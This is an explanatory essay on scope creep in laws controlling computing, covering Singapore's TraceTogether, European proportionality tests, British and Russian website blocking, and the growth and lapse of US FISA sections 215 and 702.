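# How safety laws for computing outgrow their purpose, and how AI rules could be kept within theirs

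## What scope creep is and how the law tests a limit

Scope creep is the growth of a power or system beyond the aim its sponsors stated when they adopted it. Writers on technology and surveillance also call it mission creep or function creep. Laws that control computing are prone to it. Legislators tend to justify these laws by a narrow and serious danger, such as terrorism or the sexual abuse of children, but the tools they set up (a blocklist, a store of records, an identity check) usually work just as well for other purposes. The same problem now arises for rules on artificial intelligence, from export controls on chips to laws on the companies that train the most capable models.

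Singapore's Covid-19 contact-tracing programme, TraceTogether, is a small example. It began as a phone app that logged which users had been near each other, so that health officials could find people exposed to the virus. According to MustShareNews' *Police Asked For TraceTogether Data To Solve Punggol Field Murder*, the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, told a press conference on 8 June 2020 that the data would be used "purely for contact tracing, period". Seven months later another minister, Desmond Tan, told Parliament that the police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, the country's general law on criminal investigations. The American think tank CSIS noted in *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* that this contradicted lawmakers' earlier statements.

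The police had asked for the data before the promise. In a February 2021 speech, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, Tan said that they had made one request, for a murder in May 2020, and got nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app. Balakrishnan took responsibility for the error and, according to Techgoondu's *Restrictions on use of TraceTogether data are good* (2021), had noticed a potential problem only in October. Nobody involved seems to have set out to turn a health measure into a police tool.

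### Creep and open extension

The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops observed that hundreds of publications a year complain of function creep, but that nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data, meaning what people suppose the system is for. Koops calls this kind of change "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". The change is transformative because it alters the kind of thing the system does, and imperceptible because it looks like another small step in what the system already does. It is contestable because people should have debated it but did not get the chance.

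That last point separates creep from an ordinary change of policy. A legislature may decide that a power it adopted against one danger should also be used against another. If it names the new use, debates it and votes, it has extended the law openly, and voters who object know who is responsible. Koops says that creep differs from innovation because people do not sufficiently acknowledge that the change needs discussion. Both happened in Singapore. In May 2020 the police used an old code to get the data, though no one had decided that they should. In February 2021 Parliament took up a bill confining police use to listed categories of serious offence.

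The line is not always clear, because legislators can vote openly for ten small amendments without ever debating their combined effect. A vote also means little if the new use sits in a technical schedule that few members read. It therefore helps to ask separately whether a control has grown past its stated aim, which is a matter of record, and whether anyone with authority openly chose the growth and gave good reasons for it.

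Kornweitz raises a more basic objection to the term "creep" in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, a research group on AI and society. Kornweitz argues that engineers build systems such as face recognition to be repurposed, so repurposing is how these systems normally operate, and to call it "creep" is to pretend that somebody had them under control. Whoever holds power also defines what counts as the proper purpose. This is persuasive as a criticism of how people talk about software, but it has less force against a statute, because the sponsors put their reasons on the record and a judge or journalist can compare a later use with those reasons. Even so, a drafter should expect a new capability to attract other users.

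### Five directions of growth

Controls grow in five directions, often several at once. The most familiar is towards new purposes. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of how China might trace the owners of AI agents, describes the usual path, in which officials allowed to trace people for serious crime start tracing them for administrative infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance.

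A control can also come to cover more people, as when a police database of offenders keeps the records of acquitted suspects. More agencies can gain access to it. *Function creep and privacy*, a study in the repository of the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, counts linking two systems with different functions as creep, even if neither system changes. A duty can also move between layers of technology, from websites to the network, the app store, the operating system or the chip. Finally, a temporary measure can outlast the emergency that justified it.

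A law limited in one direction can still grow in the others. For example, it can keep strictly to its purpose and still come to cover ten times as many people. Some changes fit none of the five directions. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses "drift" to describe a system that keeps the same official role while its operation shifts towards one function. This is harder to spot than a new use because nothing on paper has changed.

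### The proportionality test

European judges have a settled method for deciding whether a control goes too far, based on two texts. The Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the European Union's institutions, and its member states when they apply EU law. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets it. The European Convention on Human Rights is a separate, older treaty that also binds Britain, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces it. Both texts protect private life and let governments restrict it under certain conditions. American constitutional law has no single equivalent, though American courts ask related questions about aims and means in free-speech cases.

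A restriction first needs a proper basis in law. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-61/22 / Judgment* (2024) reproduces paragraphs from a Court of Justice ruling on an EU regulation that put two fingerprints in every identity card. The court held that the act itself must define how far it limits a right, though its terms may be open enough to adapt to changing circumstances. The European Court of Human Rights similarly requires that people be able to foresee when officials may act, and that there be safeguards against arbitrary use of power. Its *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) explains that if a measure fails this test, the court need not examine it further.

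The proportionality test has four steps, which the UK Supreme Court set out in *Shvidler*, a 2025 sanctions case. British judges apply them under the Convention. The Luxembourg court combines the first two steps, and the Strasbourg court conducts most of the inquiry under the phrase "necessary in a democratic society", but the substance is much the same.

The first step is to identify a legitimate aim. Article 8 of the Convention lists the permitted aims, including national security, the prevention of crime and the protection of health, and governments can usually find one that fits. *Legal Constraints*, a chapter of a British review of surveillance powers, notes that courts almost always accept the stated aim. The Strasbourg guide contains one rule relevant to scope creep. When a state penalises someone, it must show that its authorities had the legitimate aim in mind when they acted, so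 a better reason devised later for the hearing should not be enough.

The second test is suitability. The measure must have a rational connection to its aim, which means it must be capable of helping to achieve that aim. This is also usually a low bar.

At the third step, necessity, the court looks for a less intrusive measure that would achieve the aim equally well. Under the Luxembourg test, a government can therefore defeat a gentler option by showing that it would work somewhat less well. The Strasbourg court places "necessary" somewhere between indispensable and merely useful, and requires the state to demonstrate a "pressing social need".

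The European Court of Human Rights applied this step in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). A user of the messaging service Telegram challenged a Russian law that required services to help the authorities decrypt messages, and the court ruled against Russia. According to EU Law Analysis (2024), the judges accepted that a way into encrypted messages would weaken security for every user, including the great majority whom nobody suspected. *European Court of Human Rights confirms*, a summary by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that they also noted other methods, including forensic work on seized devices.

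The fourth step is balance, because even a necessary measure may harm rights more than its benefits justify. The Council of Europe's *Right to respect for private and family life* gives the example of *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, in which the police kept the DNA and fingerprints of people who had been acquitted or whose charges had been dropped. The law allowed this, and preventing crime was a permitted aim, but the judges rejected a blanket rule that made no exceptions for such people.

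A court may accept a control that affects many people even when relatively few abuses are known. The EU's identity-card rule could affect some 370 million of its then 440 million citizens, and one objection was that authorities had detected only 38,870 fraudulent cards between 2013 and 2017. *ECJ Ruling on Fingerprints in Identity Cards* (Pingen, 2024) reports that the Luxembourg court nevertheless found the fingerprint duty compatible with fundamental rights, in part because fingerprints alone do not give an overview of a person's private life. Even a successful challenge may leave a control in place for some time. The court struck down the regulation because legislators had used the wrong legal basis, but it kept the rules in effect for up to two years from the start of 2025 while they wrote a replacement.

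Judges also leave national authorities some room to make their own assessment, which the Strasbourg court calls the margin of appreciation. For general measures, the width of that margin depends partly on the quality of parliamentary and judicial review. A use that no parliament examined therefore seems to deserve less deference than one that members debated, and this is perhaps the test's most useful feature against scope creep.

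### The test on an invented measure

Suppose five people are murdered in one year with a garden pesticide that their killers bought online. Parliament then orders online shops to check the identity of anyone who buys any gardening product, and to keep the records for ten years. Preventing murder is a legitimate aim. The measure is suitable if it would deter or expose some killers, although its connection to that aim looks weak if they can buy the same pesticide for cash at a market stall.

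This law fails the necessity test. A register covering only buyers of the few products that contain the poison would protect people equally well, and if detectives always ask for records within a year, keeping them for another nine adds nothing. If Parliament narrowed the law accordingly, a court would still have to weigh registering perhaps forty thousand gardeners against the lives the register might save, and consider who can open it and whether a judge must approve. The narrowed law would probably pass that test.

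Three years later the tax office asks for the register to find gardeners who do not declare their income. The earlier answer does not justify this use, because the aim is new, tax inspectors have other methods, and the reason for recording forty thousand purchases was to save lives. A court that applied the four steps again might well refuse the request. But it would apply them only if someone brought a case, and the gardeners may never learn that the tax office asked.

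### Limits that legislators can write in advance

Because court rulings come late, legislators sometimes build limits into the law itself. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This keeps a temporary power from becoming permanent through neglect and gives opponents a fixed occasion to demand evidence. But the clause does not stop the power from growing before that date, and legislators may still renew the power out of habit.

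A review clause is weaker. It requires someone to report by a set date on how the law works, but the law continues whatever the report contains. A good review can reveal an unannounced use of the law if the reviewer has access to the records and legislators read the result.

Purpose limitation bars authorities from using data or powers for any purpose other than the one for which they obtained them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, its main data protection law, requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing that is incompatible with them. This is the most direct barrier to new purposes and new agencies. Its weaknesses are that "incompatible" is open to argument and that some other laws override it. Kornweitz points to the broad mandates that let police and intelligence agencies set the principle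 aside in the name of national security.

Some scholars want engineers to build the limit into the software, so that a police system pauses at a doubtful query until a person approves it. Kornweitz replies that a pause can hurt people, such as those who need the processing to get their documents. Code also cannot determine what the law will permit next year. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* acknowledges that the requirement for legal process in its own design helps only while the range of admissible legal orders stays narrow.

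A delegated power lets a minister or agency change a law's reach without a new act of the legislature. Such a power is useful because technology changes faster than legislatures can pass laws, and an official can use it to narrow an outdated rule as well as to widen it. The danger is that a law can be widened with far less debate than the original act received. Legislators can reduce this danger by setting criteria in the act or by keeping a vote on each change, and without such conditions the power does very little to limit the law's reach.

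### Four technical terms

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can decrypt a message, so the company that carries it cannot read it. Telegram does not use it by default. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that ordinary Telegram chats are encrypted between the user and the company's server, which is weaker protection.

Hash matching compares a short fingerprint of a file with a list of fingerprints of other files. Companies use it to find copies of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images and videos of the sexual abuse of children. The method works the same way for any subject matter, so it will find copies of whatever files someone puts on the list.

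Client-side scanning checks content on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption. The encryption stays intact, but the scan happens while the content is readable.

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age, from checking identity documents to estimating age from a photograph of the face. To keep children out, a service generally has to check adults as well.

### Five questions for every case

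A website blocklist and an export licence for chips work very differently, but the same five questions apply to both. What aim did the sponsors state? What did people later use the control for? Did its use grow through a new statute, a minister's order, a court ruling, a company's decision, or an old law that covered more than people had realised? What limit did the law contain? What effect did that limit have?

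TraceTogether was built for contact tracing, but the police later used a general criminal code to obtain its data for a murder investigation. At first the only limit was a minister's word, which did not bind the police. The statutory list of offences came afterwards. In the later *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, the home affairs minister, Shanmugam, still counted only the one police request, from May 2020. It is hard to tell from that count whether the list restrained the police or they had little use for the data.

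## Website blocking: from child abuse images to copyright and politics

Britain's main system for blocking websites began without a statute. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity founded in 1996, runs a hotline where people can report CSAM. Its analysts check each report and ask British hosts to remove illegal material, but they have less influence over foreign hosts. Clayton's *Failures in a Hybrid Content Blocking System* reports that the IWF found some foreign sites stayed up for a considerable time. In late 2003 BT, one of the country's largest internet providers, therefore decided to block its customers' access to the addresses in the IWF's database. Its filter, Cleanfeed, went live in June 2004. Other providers adopted the list voluntarily, and by 2008 the IWF said the list covered 95% of residential providers.

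### How Cleanfeed worked

The cheapest way to block a website is by its IP address, the number that identifies the server it runs on. This can also block unrelated sites, because sites often share a server. Clayton cites a survey of .com, .net and .org sites in which 87.3% shared an IP address with at least one other site, and 69.8% with fifty or more. A provider can instead send all traffic through a proxy, an intermediate computer that reads the full web address (URL) of each page. This is precise but expensive. BT combined the two methods.

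Suppose the IWF lists one page on a large photo-sharing site. BT looks up the site's IP address and gives it to its routers. When a customer requests anything from that IP address, the routers divert the request to a proxy, which compares the full URL with the IWF's list. If the URL matches, the customer gets a "page unavailable" error; otherwise, the proxy fetches the page. Requests to other IP addresses never reach the proxy, so BT could use low-cost equipment.

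The error looked like the one for a missing page, so customers could not tell that BT had blocked something or know who to complain to.

### The Wikipedia block of 2008

In December 2008 someone reported a Wikipedia page about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German band Scorpions, whose original cover showed a naked girl. The IWF judged the image potentially illegal and listed the page. According to The Register's *IWF pulls Wikipedia from child porn blacklist* (2008), the listing led six providers to send all their Wikipedia traffic through a few proxies, which unexpectedly made large numbers of British users seem to share the same addresses. Wikipedia's administrators could no longer tell vandals from other users, so they barred unregistered users in most of the country from editing.

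In *Censorship in the United Kingdom disenfranchises tens of thousands of Wikipedia editors* (Walsh, 2008), the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, objected that no jurisdiction, to its knowledge, had held the image illegal, and that the filter had hidden a neutral article along with the picture.

The IWF reviewed its decision with police officers under its appeals procedure, and they confirmed the original assessment. The board then removed the page from the blocklist anyway, because the image had existed for so long and was so widely available. The *IWF Annual Report*, quoted by McIntyre (2009), conceded that an effort to make such images less available had had the opposite effect.

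The IWF was still looking for indecent images of children, so this was not scope creep. But the formal appeal had failed, and the board used its discretion to unblock the Wikipedia page amid heavy press coverage, an outcome the owner of a small website could hardly count on.

### Newzbin2 and the move to copyright

BT foresaw that copyright owners might want to use Cleanfeed. McIntyre (2011), in *Newzbin2*, quotes a BT director who said in 2004 that the company would "simply cancel the project" if the pressure to extend it became too great. The director also thought BT was unlikely to be sued. Seven years later, six Hollywood studios took BT to court, and a film industry representative said they chose BT because it was the largest provider and already had Cleanfeed.

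The studios wanted to stop Newzbin, a subscription site that helped its members find pirated films. The High Court ruled against it in 2010 and it soon closed, but unknown operators opened an identical site, Newzbin2, beyond the court's reach. The studios then turned to section 97A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which lets the High Court issue an injunction against a service provider that has "actual knowledge" of someone using its service to infringe copyright. The government had added the section in 2003, a year before Cleanfeed went live, to implement an EU directive, but rights holders had not yet used it to get a site blocked.

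BT lost on every point in *Twentieth Century Fox v BT* (2011). *NewzBin2* (Meale, 2011) explains that Mr Justice Arnold held that BT knew enough about Newzbin2 without having details of each infringement, and that blocking one site did not amount to the general monitoring that EU law forbids. BT warned that a flood of similar requests would follow, but Arnold expected the effort and expense to limit requests to the worst offenders.

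The form of the order depended on Cleanfeed, though those answers did not. Under the draft order in SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011), BT would comply if it used "the system known as Cleanfeed". In a passage McIntyre quotes, Arnold called the order clear and precise because it merely required BT to use existing technology for a different purpose. BT accepted that this was feasible and did not say it would cost too much.

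McIntyre concludes that, because of Cleanfeed, BT could no longer argue that blocking had no clear legal basis or that its obligations would be uncertain. The second point is convincing, but the first is less so because section 97A applied to providers with or without a filter. A provider that had never built one could still have argued seriously about cost and feasibility, which both matter to proportionality. Reusing the filter also put the original system at some risk. The BBC's *BT ordered to block links to Newzbin 2 website* reported that Newzbin2 had threatened to break BT's filters.

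Parliament had passed a separate blocking power in the Digital Economy Act 2010, but ministers had to take further action before it could take effect. Six days after the Newzbin2 judgment, the government announced that it would not bring that power into force. Copyright blocking in Britain therefore grew from an older provision that few people had noticed.

### Trade marks and the present scale

In 2014 the same judge extended blocking to trade marks in *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* (Arnold, 2014), a case about six websites that sold counterfeit luxury goods. Trade mark law had no equivalent of section 97A, so Arnold relied on the High Court's general power to grant injunctions when it is "just and convenient". He interpreted that power in light of another EU directive. SCL's *Blocking Injunctions and Trade Marks* (2016) reports that the Court of Appeal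 agreed.

By then the providers no longer depended entirely on their old filters. Sky had built a separate system just for copyright orders, and BT had added a second one. Arnold still found that each further order cost them little, partly because they had already paid for much of the technology when they implemented the IWF list and parental controls.

Arnold was uneasy about where this might lead. The claimants had confirmed about 46,000 infringing websites and had not properly explained why they chose these six. He granted the orders "after some hesitation" and added safeguards. The notice shown to customers had to name the company that obtained the block, and affected customers could ask the court to change the order. He also included a sunset clause, provisionally set at two years, whereas his earlier copyright orders had been open-ended.

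The Supreme Court added a financial limit in 2018, when it unanimously held that rights holders must reimburse providers for the cost of carrying out the orders (UKSC Blog, *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Telecommunications Plc & Anor*, 2018). This gives rights holders a reason to be selective, because they have to pay for any wider blocking they want.

The orders listed in the 2014 judgment covered 41 websites on copyright grounds, and applications were pending against 36 more. Arnold did not regard this as a flood. The total has since grown to hundreds of sites, or thousands including their proxies and mirror copies, according to ISPreview's *Rights Holders Gain More Control to Block UK Access* (2026). In May 2026 the Motion Picture Association (2026), which represents the big studios, welcomed an "omnibus" High Court order that speeds up blocking when a proven piracy service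 changes its name or domain.

Few people oppose copyright blocking orders in court. Internet providers stopped doing so after 2011, and judges granted most of the orders without a hearing. Birss (2015), in *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation & Ors v Sky UK Ltd*, required a hearing for five sites connected with Popcorn Time, an app for watching pirated films, because they raised new issues. At the hearing, some of the studios' own lawyers were unsure how the sites worked. Sky, one of the providers that carry out the orders, also obtained one in July 2023 to protect its own broadcasts, according to IRIS Merlin, a database of European media law.

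Internet providers also block sites by mistake. In August 2013 BT and Virgin blocked the website of the *Radio Times*, a television listings magazine, for four days, apparently because of an error in a notice from the Premier League.

### The case for the British system

Blocking is well suited to preventing accidental exposure. People who click on a bad link by mistake aren't trying to get round the filter, so it can protect them even if a determined person could evade it. It is hard to say how often filters prevent such accidents. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Types of Reports* counts 310,437 URLs among the reports the foundation confirmed as criminal in 2025, but that figure measures the material it found, not the views that filters prevented. A reader commenting on Light Blue Touchpaper, a computer security blog, suggested that the filter also makes it harder for someone caught with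 child abuse images to claim that they came across them by accident.

The IWF has also kept to its subject. It now supplies lists of image fingerprints as well as URLs, but it stopped dealing with incitement to racial hatred in 2011 and with obscene adult material in 2017. It was the providers that expanded the use of their filters.

Defenders of blocking for copyright can point out that the power was already in statute, that the claimant must prove infringement, and that a judge, rather than the provider, decides which sites to block and can refuse a request. The Independent's *Internet providers must not become copyright cops* even suggested that BT had reason to be pleased with its defeat, since the ruling helped keep providers from policing copyright for Hollywood.

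There is some evidence that the orders work. Arnold found in 2014 that they had been reasonably effective in reducing British use of the blocked sites, mainly by deterring casual users. The argument for a lawful extension is therefore fairly strong for copyright, but it is weaker for trade marks, because judges extended blocking to them under a general power and Parliament never voted on it.

### Russia's register

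Russia began with a July 2012 law that created a national register of banned websites. The law's sponsors presented the register as a way to protect children from harmful information. Officials could list, without a court order, pages containing CSAM, information about making or using drugs, or methods of suicide. Courts could add other material that Russian law prohibited. Roskomnadzor, the telecoms regulator, ran the register, and internet providers had to block what was on it.

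The register opened in November 2012 and soon affected people who had published nothing unlawful. In December, Vladimir Kharitonov found that providers had blocked his website about electronic publishing because it shared an IP address with a collection of cannabis-themed folk tales that the drug control agency wanted to block. Cleanfeed's second stage was designed to avoid this kind of error.

A second law, passed in December 2013, let the Prosecutor General or a deputy have a site blocked without a court order for calls to riot, engage in extremism or join unauthorised protests. In March 2014 the authorities used it against three opposition news sites, Grani.ru, Ej.ru and Kasparov.ru. Prosecutors accused Kasparov.ru, which belonged to the former chess champion Garry Kasparov, of promoting "mass disorder or extremist speech", according to The Jakarta Post's *European rights court faults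 Russia over website blocking* (2020). The owners complained that nobody had told them which pages to remove to get their sites unblocked.

On 23 June 2020 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in four cases on website blocking. It found violations of the rights to freedom of expression and to an effective remedy, according to Inforrm's *Four Russian cases on internet blocking* (2020). *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* concerned the blocking of entire news sites for their coverage. In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the Court criticised the Russian courts for failing to weigh the competing interests or examine whether the block's effects were lawful and proportionate. Russian authorities had by then also started to use blocking to protect the blocking system itself. In *Engels v. Russia* (2020), a website owner had to delete information about tools for bypassing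 filters or have the entire site blocked.

The judgments came more than six years after the authorities blocked the news sites. In 2022 the Council of Europe expelled Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention.

### Why the two countries diverged

Both systems began with the protection of children, so the stated aim does not explain the difference. The lack of a vote does not explain it either. A vote is a poor safeguard when the majority wants to silence its critics, and Russia's parliament openly approved the 2013 law, whereas Britain's never voted to use Cleanfeed for copyright.

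The more important difference was who could get a site blocked and who could challenge the decision. A British rights holder had to prove infringement to a judge, and the website's operator could ask the court to lift the block. In Russia a prosecutor could act alone, and the courts did not properly examine the decision. British ministers also gain very little when a provider blocks a pirate film site, whereas Russian officials were blocking criticism of their own government.

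The British court safeguards do not cover the IWF's list, which no judge approves. The list is limited by the IWF's narrow remit and by the providers' freedom to stop using it. BT relied on that freedom in 2004, but switching off Cleanfeed to stop the studios from using it would also have restored access to the abuse images it was built to block.

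## Communications records: counter-terrorism powers in the United States, Britain and the European Union

People seldom find out that their phone records have entered a government database, whereas the owner of a blocked website can usually discover the block because visitors complain. Phone records are a form of communications data, or metadata, which shows who contacted whom, when, for how long and sometimes from where, but not what they said. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the later bombings in Madrid and London, American and European legislators gave the authorities much wider access to this data. Britain had passed its own law a year before the 2001 attacks.

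### Section 215 and the word "relevant"

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs how American agencies gather foreign intelligence inside the United States. A secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, hears their applications. Before 2001 the FBI could use the Act to obtain business records only from transport carriers, hotels, storage firms and vehicle rental companies. It also needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act removed both limits (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*). The FBI could then demand "any tangible thing", and had only to state that it wanted the records for an investigation into foreign intelligence, terrorism or espionage.

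Librarians led the early opposition, fearing that agents would ask what people had borrowed. In March 2006 Congress responded by requiring senior FBI approval for requests for library, medical and similar records. It also required the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that what it sought was "relevant" to an investigation. This standard was tighter than the original, but two months later it became the legal basis for collecting phone records in bulk.

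David Medine chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counter-terrorism measures. In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), he told Congress that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun gathering phone records in bulk in late 2001 on the president's authority alone. The surveillance court did not approve the programme under section 215 until May 2006. Its orders, renewed about every ninety days, required certain phone companies to hand over nearly all their call records every day.

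The NSA kept the records for five years. Analysts could start a search only from a number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to associate with terrorism. The search returned every number in contact with the first, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with that second group. If each phone had been in touch with a hundred others, with no overlap, a single suspect number would lead to about a million more.

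The government reasoned that the complete set of records was relevant because terrorists' calls were somewhere in it and analysts could find them only by looking for connections across the whole set. In a passage that the news site Rappler quotes, the Board objected that this made "essentially the entire nation's calling records" relevant to every counter-terrorism investigation. It found the definition circular and inconsistent with how courts had read "relevant" in other disputes over documents.

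The Board had three further objections. The records had no link to any particular FBI investigation when the NSA collected them. The companies had to supply new records every day, although the statute covered records they already held. And the statute allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain things. The surveillance court first explained its reading of the statute in a written opinion in August 2013, seven years after it approved the programme and two months after *The Guardian* revealed the programme from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

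The Board found no evidence of bad faith, and the programme's purpose remained counter-terrorism throughout. But its coverage grew from suspects and their contacts to almost every customer of the companies concerned, an expansion Congress had not openly chosen.

### What the phone records were worth

The best argument for keeping such records is that once investigators learn of a suspect, they can trace his past calls only if the records were kept. American officials often cited Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers, who had phoned a safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA was monitoring the safe house but did not realise that he was calling from the United States. Officials argued that a database of domestic calls would have revealed this.

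In January 2014, after classified briefings, the Board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. It recommended ending the programme. Two of its five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with that recommendation. They gave more weight to uses other than foiling plots, such as quickly establishing that a foreign suspect has no accomplices in the United States.

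That is a reasonable point about how to measure value, but it doesn't show that the government needed its own copy of everyone's records. Phone companies already kept call records for billing, and an agency with a suspect's number could ask for them. A year later, the Board still marked its advice to end the programme as "not implemented" in its follow-up report, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, noted.

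### Nine extensions and a lapse

Congress had given section 215 a sunset clause in 2001. Liu traces most of the extensions that followed.

| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Extended to 3 February 2006 |
| 3 February 2006 | Extended to 10 March 2006 |
| 10 March 2006 | Extended to 31 December 2009 and added the "relevant" standard |
| 31 December 2009 | Extended to 28 February 2010, in a defence spending act |
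| 28 February 2010 | Extended to 28 February 2011 |
| 28 February 2011 | Extended to 27 May 2011 |
| 27 May 2011 | Extended to 1 June 2015 |
| 1 June 2015 | Allowed a one-day lapse, then extended to 15 December 2019 with new limits |
| 15 December 2019 | Extended to 15 March 2020 |
| 15 March 2020 | Did not renew |

Congress voted for four of these extensions while the surveillance court was secretly approving bulk collection under the section. The administration prepared classified summaries for members, but the House intelligence committee did not share the 2011 summary with the full House, so many members renewed the power without knowing its main use.

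The American Civil Liberties Union brought *ACLU v. Clapper* as a customer of Verizon, the phone company named in one of Snowden's documents. On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that section 215 did not authorise the programme. The government had argued that Congress endorsed its reading of "relevant" by renewing the section in 2010 and 2011. The judges replied that Congress could not have ratified an interpretation that the public and many members of Congress did not know about. They did not decide whether the programme was constitutional. They also did not order an immediate halt, because the section would expire in less than four weeks.

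Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June. Under the Act, phone companies would keep the records, and the government had to request them using a "specific selection term", such as a person, an account or a device. An order could not be limited only by a region or by the name of a phone company. In terrorism cases, an order could also cover the call records of the target's direct contacts. In Liu's example, Alice calls Bob and Bob calls Charles, and an order naming Alice's number could also produce the record of Bob's call to Charles.

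Even the narrower system worked badly. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting three years of call records because phone companies had sent it some it had no right to receive. It suspended the collection in 2019. The Board reported in 2020 that the system had cost about $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

The section then expired in March 2020 because the House and the Senate failed to pass the same bill, according to EFF. But an exception lets the government keep using the old power for investigations that began, or offences that occurred, before that date. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence counts three orders for business records in 2025, all under the expired version. They had three targets and brought in an estimated 268,369 phone numbers, email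 addresses and other identifiers. The office found no orders since the lapse under the stricter rules that now apply to new investigations.

### Section 702 and searches for Americans

Section 702 of FISA covers the content of messages as well as the records. Congress added it in 2008, after President George W. Bush's administration complained that getting a separate court order for each foreign target took too many resources. It let the agencies require American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad to gather foreign intelligence. That aim was always wider than counter-terrorism and included foreign affairs. The surveillance court approves the general procedures once a year but does not approve the individual targets, which ODNI estimates numbered 349,823 in 2025.

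Agencies may not target Americans under Section 702, but they collect messages that Americans send to targets. They can then search the collection for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. According to the encyclopaedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*, FBI staff made more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules between 2020 and early 2022, including searches for Black Lives Matter protesters, donors to a congressional campaign and members of Congress. Congress authorised the collection for watching foreigners, and its use for looking up Americans is a familiar kind of scope creep.

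Congress renewed section 702 for two years in April 2024, restricting some uses and adding others. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the changes. FBI staff now need approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and a written reason, before most searches for Americans. The Act also largely bars the FBI from searching only for evidence of a crime. But Congress extended the definition of foreign intelligence to the international drug trade and required procedures that allow officials to vet foreigners travelling to the United States. Legislators voted openly for these new purposes, so they are extensions rather than creep under Koops's distinction.

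The change to who must assist is harder to classify. The section used to cover phone companies, email services and other communications providers. It now covers any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications, except for hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. Officials wanted the change because the surveillance court had ruled that one company, reportedly a data centre operator, fell outside the old definition. Goitein (2026), testifying for the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, complained that the new wording covers "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations. The Justice Department promised to apply the new definition only to the type of provider in the court case, but that promise is not in the statute and a later administration could abandon it. Singapore's ministers gave a similarly non-binding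 assurance about TraceTogether, and found that it did not bind the police.

The search rules seem to have had more effect. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, reports that FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025. Most of the first drop came before the 2024 Act, when the FBI was tightening its own procedures. Goitein warns that the FBI has failed to track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher.

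The agencies have a much stronger case for section 702 than they had for the phone records. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's claim that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. According to the fact sheet, the section contributed to 95% of the FBI's technical reporting on cyber threats and 53% of its reporting on China. These are the agencies' own figures, and they measure how often analysts use the material, not how often they could have managed without it. Still, few critics want to end the collection of foreigners' messages, though they want searches about Americans to require a warrant.

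CSIS's *Section 702* argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as FBI agents investigating tax fraud need none to read returns held by the tax authority. The surveillance court has agreed four times. A federal district court disagreed in February 2025 and held that such searches normally require a warrant, though it admitted the evidence in that case because the agents had acted in good faith. The tax comparison is somewhat weak, because people file their returns knowing the government will read them, while someone who emails a cousin abroad doesn't expect that. In defence of warrantless searches, Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that agents usually run them early, before they have the evidence that a warrant requires.

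### The expiry of 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. House leaders tried to renew it for five years and then for 18 months, as President Trump had demanded, but both votes failed. Congress then extended it to 30 April, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). Congress could not agree on that renewal, and the next day it extended Section 702 for another 45 days, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

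Democratic support then collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead ODNI for a time, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Members of both parties opposed a last attempt at a temporary extension (*A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, ABC News, 2026), and section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

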